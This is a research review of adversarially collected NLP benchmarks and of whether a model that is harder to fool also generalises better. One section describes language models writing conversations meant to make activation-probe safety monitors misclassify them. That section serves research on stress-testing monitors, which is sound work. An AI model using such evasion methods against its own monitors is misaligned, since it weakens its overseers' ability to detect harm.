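The closest relative a model can have is a copy that differs only by chance. For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues retrained each of their three target models ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training examples. They then tested the copies on the questions that had fooled the original. This is how often each model's answer matched the human answer exactly:

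| | Original | Retrained, development set | Retrained, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 0.0% | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| BERT | 0.0% | 19.7% | 18.9% |
| RoBERTa | 0.0% | 15.7% | 16.1% |

Retrained copies of BERT gave exactly the right answer to about one in five of the questions that had fooled the original. There is no reason to think the copies were better models, and annotators would presumably have fooled them about as often. Some of the original's failures were specific to its training run. Similarly, students who failed an exam would on average do somewhat better on a second one without learning anything, because some of them had failed through bad luck.

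Bartolo and colleagues use these scores as a baseline for later results. A new model that exactly matches the human answer on 19% of BERT's test questions does no better than BERT trained with a different random seed. But the retrained copies of BERT still failed to match the human answer on at least 80% of the questions, so most of their errors came from something they shared with the original, such as the architecture or the training data.

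### When the weaker model scores higher

Because ANLI's second and third rounds used several copies of RoBERTa, the target didn't have to score zero on those test sets. It still scored well below the 33% expected from guessing. All the models in this table trained on SNLI and MNLI, plus the data listed (FEVER is a fact-checking dataset converted to NLI):

| Model and extra training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
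|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none (target of round 1) | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| BERT, round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| BERT, rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| RoBERTa, none | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| RoBERTa, FEVER and round 1 (target of round 2) | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| RoBERTa, FEVER and rounds 1 and 2 (target of round 3) | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |

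On the second round's test set, BERT trained on the first round scored 32.6%, while RoBERTa, the model annotators were trying to fool, scored only 19.3%. On the third round's test set, BERT trained on the first two rounds scored 33.4% and the RoBERTa target scored 20.4%. Yet RoBERTa did better than BERT on every test that didn't involve fooling it. The second round's RoBERTa target, for example, led BERT by 24 points on the first round's test set, by 1.5 points on SNLI and by more than 4 on MNLI.

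BERT scored higher than RoBERTa but no better than guessing, so its scores aren't evidence that it had learned anything RoBERTa hadn't. RoBERTa did worse than guessing because every example in the set was one that some copy of it had labeled incorrectly. Adding the first round's data to RoBERTa's training raised its score on the first round by almost 15 points but lowered its score on the second by 5, because the second round's examples were selected for fooling that exact configuration.

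Models related to the target are also at a disadvantage. The RoBERTa models that annotators never targeted scored between 22% and 25% on the last two rounds, whereas BERT without any training on ANLI scored about 29%. Nie and colleagues conclude that annotators found weaknesses of RoBERTa in general, and that each family of models has its own weaknesses, possibly because each learned from different text.

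Training on all three rounds reduces a model's handicap on examples collected to fool it, but doesn't remove it. After this training, RoBERTa led BERT by 16 points on the first round, which had targeted BERT, but by less than one point on each of the other two, which had targeted RoBERTa. XLNet, which had never been a target, beat RoBERTa on those two rounds, although it was behind on the first round, SNLI and MNLI.

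*Beat the AI* reports a milder version of the same reversal. After training on SQuAD and all the adversarial questions, BERT's word-overlap F1 score was 1.5 points higher than RoBERTa's on the questions that had fooled RoBERTa. On the questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa was 2.9 points ahead. RoBERTa also led by 3.1 points on the questions written against BiDAF, which are a fairer test of these two models because neither was the target.

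### Harder for everyone, but not equally hard

Two targets are too few to tell whether this is a general problem. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models with between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Having people write a new test set against each model would have cost too much, so they filtered existing sets with an algorithm called AFLite. AFLite uses a partly trained version of the target model to turn each example into a list of numbers. Many simple classifiers then predict the labels from those numbers, and AFLite removes the examples that enough of them get right. It repeats this until few easy examples remain.

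Phang and colleagues used each of 18 models to filter the validation sets of MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice datasets about everyday situations. They then tested fully trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered set, averaging the results over three training runs and three filtering runs. Filtering with stronger models generally produced harder sets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the set filtered with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa.

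The ranking of the models changed with the choice of target, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. Some of this instability is noise, because a few examples can move a model several places when all the models score between 35% and 45%. But noise should move some models up and others down. When Phang and colleagues tested each model on a set filtered with that same model, none rose in the ranking, and all fell several places except the weakest, which were already near the bottom. Selection against the target explains this much better than noise does. The filter also favoured examples whose labels people disagreed about, so the comparisons depended on the most contestable part of each dataset.

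This evidence is about filtering, in which nobody writes anything to fool a model. Phang and colleagues also tested their models on two human-written sets, ANLI and the questions from *Beat the AI*, after training them only on ordinary data. Stronger models still tended to do better, but on ANLI's last two rounds most models scored at about chance. The largest DeBERTa models did better than that, and RoBERTa-Large was clearly below chance. The researchers say they can't draw strong conclusions because annotators had tried to fool only two of their 18 models. Their title says such sets "may not be fair", and that caution is appropriate for human-written sets.

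Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, worry about researchers competing on such sets, because a new model can reach the top of the leaderboard by making either fewer errors than the target or just different ones. A team could even pretrain its model on text that the target never saw, so that the two models' mistakes coincide less often. XLNet averaged higher than RoBERTa on ANLI but did worse on ordinary NLI, which may be an unintended example of the same effect.

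Bowman and Dahl also object that the stored examples may barely test what the target model already does well. If the target handles negation well, for example, few examples about negation will fool it, so the stored set will contain few of them. A later model could then be bad at negation without losing many points. Bowman and Dahl add that anyone could build a test entirely from one model's errors, as long as it makes some. That model could therefore score zero on the test and still be 99% accurate elsewhere.

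These objections apply much less to live attacks than to stored examples. If a new model makes different errors from the old target, annotators who attack it directly can find those errors. Bowman and Dahl accept periodic live competitions between systems, alongside an ordinary benchmark.

### Using several target models

One reply is to select examples using a wider range of models. Bartolo and colleagues recommend targeting several models so that the results depend less on any one of them, and Nie and colleagues point out that their procedure would work with a mixture of architectures. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several models too, or weighting examples by which models they fooled. They note that this would take more resources and wouldn't stop the filter from favouring examples with contested labels.

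How much a mixture helps depends on how it works. Suppose each annotator faces one of k models, chosen at random for each attempt, and that each model contributes the same number of successful examples. Suppose also that every model, in the mixture or not, gets a share a of the examples that fooled a different model right. A model in the mixture gets none of its own examples right, so the expected scores are:

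model in the mixture: a × (k − 1) / k

model outside it: a

If a = 40%, a model gets 40% of the examples that fooled other models right. On a test set with equal shares of examples that fooled each of four models, those four would score 30% and an equally good outside model would score 40%. With ten models, the gap shrinks to four points. Mixing makes comparisons among the included models fairer, because they all have the same handicap, but outside models keep an advantage. If researchers kept only examples that fooled every included model, those models would all score zero and the set couldn't rank them.

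Collecting examples against several copies of one architecture helps much less than collecting them against several architectures. The copies share most of their errors, so an example that fools one usually fools the others, but is less likely to fool an unrelated model. ANLI used copies of RoBERTa as targets, and they still scored below chance.

A second safeguard is to score models on all the rounds, as Kiela and colleagues advise for Dynabench. This stops a model from ranking first just by avoiding one target's errors, but a family that was the target more often is still at a disadvantage. In ANLI, BERT was the target in one round, RoBERTa in two and XLNet in none. Separate scores for each target are more informative than an average because they show whether a model does worse only on the sets collected against its own family.

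No mixture of existing models can guarantee a fair or complete test of future ones. A future model may have a weakness that none of the current models has. Annotators had no reason to look for it, and if they came across it by accident, the researchers discarded the example because it didn't fool the target. A high score therefore means that the new model avoids many of the old models' errors, but it is weak evidence that the model makes no new ones. A model that shares its architecture or pretraining text with one of the targets will also tend to score lower than an equally good model that doesn't.

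### How the sets age

A test set written to fool one model may be fairly easy for the next generation of models. This was already true of the questions written against BiDAF when Bartolo and colleagues published them. BiDAF had an F1 score of 5.5% on the test questions, while RoBERTa trained on all of the data had 74.1%. A single human checker had 78.5%, which left little room to measure progress beyond RoBERTa.

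ANLI has stayed difficult for longer. In 2020, RoBERTa trained on all three rounds scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on their test sets. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral's models, with up to 405 billion parameters, on the third round's development set. The models did poorly when the prompt contained no solved examples and much better with even one, but none reached 70%.

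*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) gives newer scores, from tests of eight language models on all three rounds. The models were given the two texts, without any solved examples, and were asked for a one-word answer. Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering, and the other models answered directly.

| | ANLI, average of three rounds | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 71.8% |
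| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6% | 80.7% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6% | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7% | 74.2% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6% | 67.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4% | 88.8% |

RoBERTa averaged 56.1% when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reran it. Without solved examples in the prompt, six of the eight models therefore beat RoBERTa, which was trained on 163,000 ANLI examples, and Muse Glimmer roughly matched it. ANLI was no harder than MNLI for Grok, but Grok's scores come from only 400 items per task.

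These scores probably understate what current systems can do. Seven of the models weren't allowed to reason, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and all the results depend on a single prompt. Some models also overused one label. Muse Glimmer gave the same label to 56% of the first round's items, although each label is correct for a third of them. Scores for the strongest models are hard to find because developers rarely publish them. Madaan and colleagues found that the GPT-3 paper was the only major release paper to include an NLI benchmark.

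Solved examples in the prompt can still raise a model's score. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six small and mid-sized open models on ANLI's third round, scoring them by the average F1 over the three labels. Without examples, the scores ranged from 45.5% to 61.5%. With the best selection of examples for each model, they ranged from 50.4% to 66.8%. On *Beat the AI*, one of these models, Microsoft's Phi-4, rose from 42.4% to 66.0%. Part of this gain probably came from learning how short an answer should be, since extra words lower the score.

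The 2026 results for individual rounds are only available for OLMo, but they suggest that the selection against RoBERTa still matters. These figures correct for OLMo's preference for particular labels, which raises its averages by about two points:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on ANLI | 73.5% | 49.3% | 45.5% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 74.0% | 61.1% | 56.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 63.0% | 50.1% | 47.5% |

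The larger OLMo model is level with RoBERTa on the round written against BERT and more than 11 points ahead on the two written against RoBERTa. The smaller one is 10 points behind on the first round and about level on the others. We would expect this pattern from selecting examples that fooled the target model, though later rounds may also need abilities that OLMo has and RoBERTa lacks. Both OLMo models still score lowest on the third round, so its difficulty isn't only due to RoBERTa's particular weaknesses. An old set may even be fairer for comparing two modern models, if neither is much more closely related than the other to the model the set was written against.

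A newer problem is that language models may have seen the test items during training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the text used to pretrain OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for 13-word sequences from ANLI. They found sequences from the passages of 72% of first-round items, 71% of second-round items and 34% of third-round items, which is unsurprising because most of those passages come from Wikipedia. They found at most 4% of the longer hypotheses, and a model can't have memorised the right label for an item without seeing its hypothesis. Madaan and colleagues found that nearly all ANLI items overlapped with the pretraining text of two models they had trained, but they saw no convincing sign that this had raised the scores.

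Familiar passages may still help a little. GPT-4o kept 37% of its advantage over guessing on ANLI when it saw only the hypotheses, perhaps because it already knew some of the facts. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) argues that ANLI would remain a robust test even if models had seen some of the items, because annotators designed them to be difficult. But a model that has memorised an item's label can answer correctly however difficult the item is. The better argument for relying on ANLI is that its hypotheses seem to be mostly absent from the text researchers could search. Nobody outside the companies can check this for closed models, and a search of pretraining text would miss ANLI examples that a developer used later, in fine-tuning.

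## Does a lower fooling rate go with better accuracy on held-out test sets?

A lower fooling rate often goes with better accuracy on held-out test sets, but not reliably. When researchers replace a weak target model with a much stronger one, the fooling rate usually falls and test scores usually rise. But in one randomised study, workers fooled the model with the better test scores more often. In another experiment, a model became harder to fool over 20 rounds without improving on other texts.

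The answer also depends on the test set, because some sets resemble the annotators' attacks much more closely than others.

| Test set | Where the examples come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Attempts that fooled some model | ANLI's test sets |
| Original distribution | The same source as the model's ordinary training data | SQuAD, for a model trained on SQuAD |
| Independent, expert-written | Experts working without a model in the loop | HateCheck, for hate speech |
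| Shifted distribution | Other kinds of text or other styles of question | Trivia questions, for a model trained on Wikipedia |

High accuracy on an adversarial set is weak evidence that a lower fooling rate reflects more than resistance to deliberate attack, because both measure that resistance. The other three kinds of test are more informative.

### Target models on the original distribution

In *Beat the AI*, the target models with higher SQuAD scores had lower fooling rates, but SQuAD error fell by 72% from the weakest model to the strongest, while the fooling rate fell by only 26%.

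In ANLI, the fooling rate fell much more than the test error. Nie and colleagues tested each round's target model on SNLI and MNLI, which were part of its training data. Between the first target and the third, the validated fooling rate on Wikipedia passages fell by 62%, while the error rate fell by 18% on SNLI (from 8.7% to 7.1%) and by 32% on MNLI (from 13.3% to 9.0%). In *Beat the AI*, test error fell 2.8 times as fast as the fooling rate, so there is no fixed ratio between the two measures.

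The matching rankings are also weaker evidence than they seem. Both projects deliberately used stronger models as they went on, and with only three models, the two measures would rank them in the same order one time in six by chance.

### A model that was better and easier to fool

The randomised comparison of BERT and ELECTRA by Kaushik and colleagues, in which workers fooled ELECTRA more often, is a sharper test. The researchers also tested both models on the adversarial questions from *Beat the AI* and on 12 datasets from a 2019 competition called MRQA, which include trivia, news and biomedical questions. Averaging the F1 scores within each group of datasets gives:

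| | BERT | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate (approximate) | 27% | 35% |
| F1, original distribution | 80.5% | 81.2% |
| F1, three adversarial sets | 16.4% | 25.3% |
| F1, twelve other datasets | 30.8% | 40.1% |

ELECTRA scored higher on all 15 datasets, and on the twelve that make up the last row, its average lead was more than nine points. But annotators fooled it more often, so choosing between the two models by fooling rate would have meant picking the lower-scoring one.

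This comparison covers only one pair of models, with one trained copy of each, and labelling errors may account for part of the gap in fooling rates. ELECTRA scored higher even on the stored adversarial questions, which suggests that the workers found weaknesses particular to it that those questions didn't contain.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Earlier projects had stopped after three or four rounds, and Wallace and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if the cycle continued for much longer. A full-sized version would have taken years, so they limited the task to ten passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books. With hundreds of statements about each passage to learn from, a model can improve quickly from round to round.

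Each of three groups of 104 to 121 workers wrote 550 hypotheses per round for 20 rounds. The first group worked without a model. The second tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model. The third started with the same model, but the researchers retrained it after every round on everything that group had written. Workers wrote ten hypotheses about a single passage, which gave those in the second and third groups time to learn how the model behaved. These workers earned a bonus for each hypothesis that fooled the model and passed the check. The three groups worked in parallel at the same time of day, and nobody could join more than one.

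The fooling rate fell over the rounds against the updated model but stayed roughly level against the frozen one, apart from differences between the workers who took part in each round. This suggests that retraining caused the fall.

To see whether the training data also improved accuracy, the researchers used a test set that they and some colleagues had written about the same ten passages without a model in the loop. It had 979 statements after checking. For each group and round, they trained a model on all the data the group had produced so far, with five random starting points.

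The ordinary data gave the best test accuracy over the first four rounds, but by round 20 the order had reversed. The model trained on the third group's data reached 84.4% on the 979 statements and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the latter. The accuracy from the data written against the frozen model was in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. Individual human workers did much better than any of the models, at 93.2%.

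The third group's data gave the best results even though it was the smallest set after checking. It was more varied, with 25,600 distinct pairs of adjacent words compared with 23,300 in an equally large sample of the ordinary data. Its sentences were also longer, and its labels were harder to guess from the hypotheses alone (a model did so correctly for 69.7% of the examples, compared with 75.4% of the ordinary ones). Wallace and colleagues suggest that a model struggles to learn from a small number of hard, varied examples but benefits more from them once there are many.

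Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each as ordinary ones, but the researchers still consider them better value because accuracy with ordinary data soon levelled off. In their results, however, ordinary data was both cheaper and more useful in the first few rounds, so it is the better choice for anyone who can't afford more than that.

The advantage persisted but shrank when the researchers trained a newer model, ALBERT, on the same three datasets. Its accuracy was 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the data written against the frozen model and 85.8% with the data written against the updated model. ALBERT made 16% fewer errors with the updated-model data than with the ordinary data, compared with 26% fewer for the original model. It got about 12 more of the 979 statements right with the updated-model data than with the frozen-model data.

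In the third group, the model's fooling rate fell over the same rounds in which its training data became more useful for the expert test. This is some of the best evidence that a lower fooling rate goes with better accuracy, but nobody tried to fool the models trained on the ordinary data. Their accuracy also rose with more training, and they may have become harder to fool too, perhaps almost as hard as the updated model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ranking the three training methods by fooling rate would give the same order as the expert test.

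The expert test may also have slightly favoured the adversarial data, because the test's writers drew loosely on a list of reasoning types that Williams and colleagues had compiled for ANLI's adversarial examples. A second test, which pooled held-out examples from each group, gave the same ranking, but two thirds of those examples came from workers who were trying to fool a model.

Wallace and colleagues also ran two tests on other texts. HANS contains NLI items that models get wrong if they assume a text implies any statement that uses the same words. The "mismatched" part of MNLI contains types of text absent from MNLI's training data. On both tests, the final models from all three groups had about the same accuracy as the model from before the first round. Twenty rounds of attack and retraining had made the model harder to fool and better at judging new statements about ten passages, but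 had not noticeably improved its accuracy on other texts.

This doesn't show that adversarial training never helps with other texts. The roughly 7,000 examples covered only ten passages, and the starting model had already trained on three large NLI datasets. The workers also attacked the model only on those ten passages. They might have fooled it just as easily as before on a new passage, in which case the fooling rate and the accuracy would agree again. The researchers hope that the same procedure with many more passages would produce generally better models, but their experiment couldn't test this.

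### Hate speech and HateCheck

Vidgen and colleagues found much larger gains on an outside test. Their 20 trained annotators tried to fool a new RoBERTa model in each of four rounds. The first model had trained on 11 public datasets, and each later one also trained on data from the earlier rounds.

The researchers then tested the models on HateCheck, a suite that Röttger and other researchers had built from a literature review and interviews with 21 people who worked for non-governmental organisations. It has 29 types of test, 18 of them hateful and 11 harmless but easily confused with hate, with 3,728 entries in total. Here are the results for three of the models:

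| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate, all entries | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.7% |
| Fooling rate, hateful entries | 49.2% | 29.7% | 31.7% |
| Fooling rate, harmless entries | 64.6% | 38.9% | 23.7% |
| HateCheck, all entries | 60% | about 84% | 95% |
| HateCheck, hateful entries | under 57% | 91% | 95% |
| HateCheck, harmless entries | over 67% | 67% | 93% |

(The text of the paper swaps the rates for hateful and harmless entries in the first and last rounds, but only the arrangement in its table, used here, adds up to the totals. The "about", "under" and "over" figures follow from the scores in the paper and the fact that 69% of HateCheck's entries are hateful.)

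Overall, the two measures improved together. The fooling rate halved, and HateCheck errors fell from 40% to 5%. The first model's score of 60% was very poor, since a program that labelled everything hateful would have scored 69%. Google's Perspective, the best of four other systems that Röttger and colleagues had tested, scored 77%.

The breakdown by label is less reassuring. Between the first two models, the fooling rate on harmless entries fell from 64.6% to 38.9%, but the second model did worse than the first on HateCheck's harmless entries. It was much better at catching hate, partly because it called more things hateful. One reason for the mismatch could be that the annotators' work had changed. In the second round, the researchers gave them a list of 22 kinds of trick to try, and half of the entries were offline edits, not live attacks. The fooling rate would have misled a platform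 that wanted to avoid deleting harmless posts.

The third model had a fooling rate of 27.8%, almost the same as the fourth. Vidgen and colleagues think the rate understates how much the models improved, because the annotators grew more skilled and wrote harder entries. In the last two rounds, the annotators also took inspiration from real hateful posts. This explanation is plausible, but there was no frozen model to measure how much harder the attacks had become.

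The researchers warn that passing HateCheck's tests shows that a model lacks certain weaknesses, not that it can recognise hate speech in general. They also warn that the tricks they gave annotators in the second round target much the same weaknesses as HateCheck's tests. They found 21 matches between their data and HateCheck, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. That is too few to explain the gain, but a model could benefit from training on the same kinds of trick without seeing the same sentences. The jump from 60% to 95% therefore partly measures how well the model learned what the annotators had been told to teach it.

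Vidgen and colleagues also held out a test set from each round. They measured accuracy by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. On their own rounds' sets, the four target models fell 55, 34, 23 and 24 points short of 100%, close to their fooling rates of 55%, 34%, 28% and 28%. This agreement is nearly automatic, because each set is a sample of that round's entries, including those that failed to fool the model.

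A comparison across rounds is more useful, and in it a lower fooling rate does not always go with better accuracy. The second model had a much lower fooling rate than the first, yet it scored 62.9% on the third round's test set, while the first scored 66.1%. Both scored 60.9% on the fourth round's set. Annotators in the third and fourth rounds were attacking models that had trained on all of the second model's data, so the second model's errors may have resembled those models' errors more closely than the first model's did.

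Accuracy on a held-out test set also depends on how researchers split the data. The model scored well when they mixed every annotator's entries into both the training and test data of the second round, but its performance dropped substantially when they kept some annotators' entries out of training. The model had presumably learned how particular people write, which would also make it harder for those people to fool in the next round.

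### Training on questions that fooled a model

Another approach is to train models on successful attacks and see which test scores improve. These experiments use accuracy on stored adversarial questions as a substitute for the retrained models' fooling rate, which they don't measure. The substitute is imperfect, as the comparison of BERT and ELECTRA showed.

Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of 11,330 questions each. The sets covered the same passages, and each passage had as many questions in one set as in the others. The first set contained questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of the questions workers wrote while trying to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded. The third contained ordinary questions from workers who wrote without a model. Because the researchers assigned workers at random, differences between the resulting models should come from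 how the questions were written and selected.

They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set, alone and together with 23,100 questions from the original dataset, usually repeating each run ten times. Averaging RoBERTa's F1 scores over the datasets gives this picture:

| RoBERTa's training data | Three adversarial sets | Twelve MRQA datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions only | 37.5% | 59.1% |
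| Ordinary questions | 36.8% | 57.5% |
| Adversarial questions, random selection | 46.2% | 55.6% |
| Questions that fooled BERT | 45.5% | 51.0% |
| Original + ordinary | 42.2% | 61.4% |
| Original + adversarial, random selection | 49.7% | 60.3% |
| Original + questions that fooled BERT | 50.0% | 55.8% |

When questions that had fooled BERT were added to the original data, the average score on the adversarial test sets rose by more than 12 points, but the average on the other test sets fell by more than three. Adding the same number of ordinary questions raised both averages. The questions that had fooled BERT were by far the best addition when judged only on the adversarial sets, but for most other purposes they were worse than adding nothing.

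On 11 of the 12 datasets, RoBERTa scored 2 to 12 F1 points lower when trained only on questions that had fooled BERT than when trained only on ordinary questions. The exception was DROP, which is itself adversarial because other researchers built it with a model in the loop. On nine of the 12, BERT did significantly better when trained on ordinary questions. Training on adversarial questions did not consistently help on adversarial test sets either. ELECTRA gained nothing there from questions written against ELECTRA, and its gains from questions written against BERT disappeared once the original questions were added.

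On the adversarial sets, models trained on the random selection did almost as well as those trained on the successful attacks, or slightly better, and on the other sets they did clearly better. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that having people try to fool a model may matter more than whether they succeed. Keeping only the successful attacks also changes what the questions are about. Each development set had 1,130 questions, and the number beginning with "when" was 148 in the ordinary set, 103 in the random adversarial selection and 50 in the set that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so few of those questions fooled it.

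Bartolo and colleagues had already found a similar cost on the original distribution. They trained RoBERTa on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions, or on the same number of questions that had fooled one of their three target models, and then tested it on several datasets. Natural Questions consists of questions that people wrote without seeing the passage or a model. The table gives F1 scores:

| RoBERTa's training data | Questions that fooled RoBERTa | SQuAD | Natural Questions | DROP |
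|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD questions | 22.1% | 82.8% | 62.8% | 39.4% |
| Questions that fooled BiDAF | 39.9% | 80.0% | 66.9% | 55.4% |
| Questions that fooled BERT | 38.8% | 75.1% | 63.6% | 52.6% |
| Questions that fooled RoBERTa | 41.0% | 72.1% | 61.6% | 51.2% |

RoBERTa did worse on SQuAD when it was trained on questions that had fooled a stronger model. Training on questions that had fooled RoBERTa lowered its SQuAD score by almost 11 points and nearly doubled its score on other questions of that kind. Questions that had fooled the weakest model lowered the SQuAD score much less. They also raised the score on Natural Questions, although scores there varied a lot between runs with ordinary training data. BERT's scores followed the same pattern on SQuAD. BiDAF's SQuAD score fell by more than 30 points with each of the three adversarial training sets, and its scores on the adversarial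 questions hardly improved.

The loss on SQuAD disappears if the model also trains on SQuAD. RoBERTa scored 86.3% on SQuAD when trained on the full SQuAD training set alone, and between 86.5% and 86.7% when adversarial questions were added to the training data. Its score on the questions that had fooled RoBERTa still rose, from 26.7% to as much as 45.9%. Kaushik and colleagues also found that mixing protected accuracy on their original dataset, but models trained on the original data plus successful attacks still did worse on the 12 MRQA datasets than models trained on the original data alone. Testing only on the original distribution and the adversarial sets would not reveal this loss.

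ANLI's effect on other tests was uneven too. Nie and colleagues compared RoBERTa with and without ANLI in its training data. Adding ANLI raised accuracy on diagnostic tests of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but accuracy on negation tests hardly changed (61.9% to 62.2%), and accuracy on SNLI stayed at about 92.6%. Any overall measure of robustness, including the fooling rate, averages over skills that may improve at very different speeds.

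### Language models as attackers

Checkervarty (2026) repeated the cycle without human annotators in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. The experiment used activation probes, which are small classifiers that monitor a language model's conversations by reading its internal activations. One kind of probe detected high-stakes situations, another detected replies that could harm a person, and a third classified whether a reply followed the user's instruction.

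Training for each probe started with 50 conversations written by a language model. The same language model then tried to write conversations that the probe would misclassify, around 150 per iteration for each type of error. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged the attempts, and an attempt succeeded if the probe and the judge disagreed in the intended direction. Checkervarty kept the successes that the judge was confident about, removed the fifth that were easiest to classify from their words alone, and paired each of the rest with a minimally edited version that had the opposite label. A new probe was then trained on these pairs and the earlier data, and the process was repeated for ten iterations in total.

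The held-out tests were 14 collections of conversations, including medical transcripts and requests to software tools. Checkervarty scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so that guessing gives 0.5. In half of the runs, the attacker and the judge knew only the probe's task. In the other half, they also had a description of the kinds of conversation in the tests. These are the averages over four attacking models:

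| Probe | Tests described to attacker | Start | After 1 iteration | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | No | 0.850 | 0.887 | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| High-stakes | Yes | 0.850 | 0.897 | 0.893 | 0.902 |
| Harmful reply | No | 0.876 | 0.841 | 0.881 | 0.888 |
| Harmful reply | Yes | 0.876 | 0.840 | 0.848 | 0.878 |
| Followed instruction | No | 0.742 | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.785 |
| Followed instruction | Yes | 0.742 | 0.801 | 0.867 | 0.867 |

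Most of the improvement came within three iterations, and some of it was later lost. The largest gains came from attackers that had information about what the tests looked like, so those tests weren't fully independent of the attacks. No run ended with a higher score than the best probe trained on non-adversarial conversations, which a language model had written from a detailed description. When Checkervarty combined the successful attacks of three attackers that hadn't seen the description, the high-stakes probe scored 0.12 lower than when it was trained on the same attackers' starting data alone.

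Checkervarty doesn't report the attackers' success rate in each iteration, so we can't tell whether the probes became harder to fool while their test scores levelled off. The experiment shows only that many rounds of attack and retraining don't guarantee steady gains on held-out tests. The probes are also much simpler than the models in the other studies and were trained on at most a few hundred examples.

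### Testing the link over many models

None of these studies correlates fooling rates with held-out scores across many different models. In most, annotators attacked only two to four models. The updated arm in Wallace and colleagues had 20 successive target models, but these were all versions of one model trained on increasing amounts of data. Fooling rate and test accuracy both depended on the amount of training data, so they would correlate strongly even if the two were otherwise barely related.

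A proper study wouldn't need an enormous number of models. Let r be the true correlation between two measures. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, the number of models needed is approximately:

n = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r)]²

By this calculation, the study needs 14 models to detect a correlation of 0.7 and 29 to detect one of 0.5. Noise in the fooling rates raises these numbers somewhat. With 800 attempts per model, about as many as in the randomised trial of synthetic training data, a fooling rate near 10% has a standard error of around 1.5 percentage points, allowing for differences between annotators. If the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, this noise will lower a true correlation of 0.7 to a measured 0.63, and the study will need 18 models, or 14,400 attempts. At the trial's rates of pay, wages and bonuses would come to about $3,600,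 not counting fees and checking.

However, a strong correlation wouldn't settle whether the fooling rate is worth measuring. Larger, better-trained models tend to do better on almost every test, so nearly any two measures of quality will correlate over a wide enough range of models. Meta AI claimed that the fooling rate is a better indicator of quality than static benchmarks. To test this, researchers would have to ask whether it predicts accuracy on an independent test set once they already know a model's ordinary benchmark score. The partial correlation measures this:

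(r_FT − r_FB × r_BT) / √[(1 − r_FB²)(1 − r_BT²)]

Here F is the share of attempts that fail to fool the model, B is its score on an ordinary benchmark, and T is its accuracy on the independent test. Suppose F and T have a correlation of 0.8. If B has a correlation of 0.9 with each of them, the partial correlation between F and T, controlling for B, is −0.05, so the fooling rate adds almost nothing to the benchmark score as a predictor of T. If B's correlation is 0.6 with F and 0.8 with T, the partial correlation is 0.67 and the fooling rate adds a lot.

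The most useful models for such a study would have similar benchmark scores and different fooling rates. BERT and ELECTRA were such a pair, and the one that annotators fooled less often was less accurate on held-out test sets.

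## Why can a model become harder to fool without generalising better?

Over 20 rounds of retraining, Wallace and colleagues made a model harder to fool without noticeably improving its accuracy on other texts. This is possible because test error and the fooling rate are averages of the same model's errors over different examples. Suppose that every example belongs to one of several types, such as questions about dates or statements with a negation. Let eₖ be the model's error rate on type k, tₖ the share of test examples of that type, and aₖ the share of attempts. Then:

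test error = Σ tₖ eₖ

fooling rate = Σ aₖ eₖ

The shares tₖ are the same for every model, but the shares aₖ vary because annotators react to the model's answers and use what they have learned about it from earlier attempts. The formulas assume that each type is equally hard for a model in the test set and in the attempts. In practice, annotators also write harder examples within each type, which can widen the gap between the two averages.

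A hypothetical model fails on half of type X inputs, half of type Y inputs, and none of the others. Type X makes up 1% of the test data but 60% of annotators' attempts to fool the model, perhaps because they have noticed that these inputs often fool it. Type Y makes up 10% of the test data and 5% of the attempts. The model's test error is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 5.5%, and its fooling rate is 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 32.5%. Retraining then eliminates the failures on type X.

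| | Test error | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| After retraining, same attempts | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| After retraining, 60% of attempts on Y | 5.0% | 30.0% |

The repair lowers the test error by only 9%, but it lowers the fooling rate by 92% (30 points) as long as annotators keep trying the same things. Once they spend 60% of their attempts on Y, the fooling rate rises by 27.5 points, almost to where it started, although the model hasn't got any worse.

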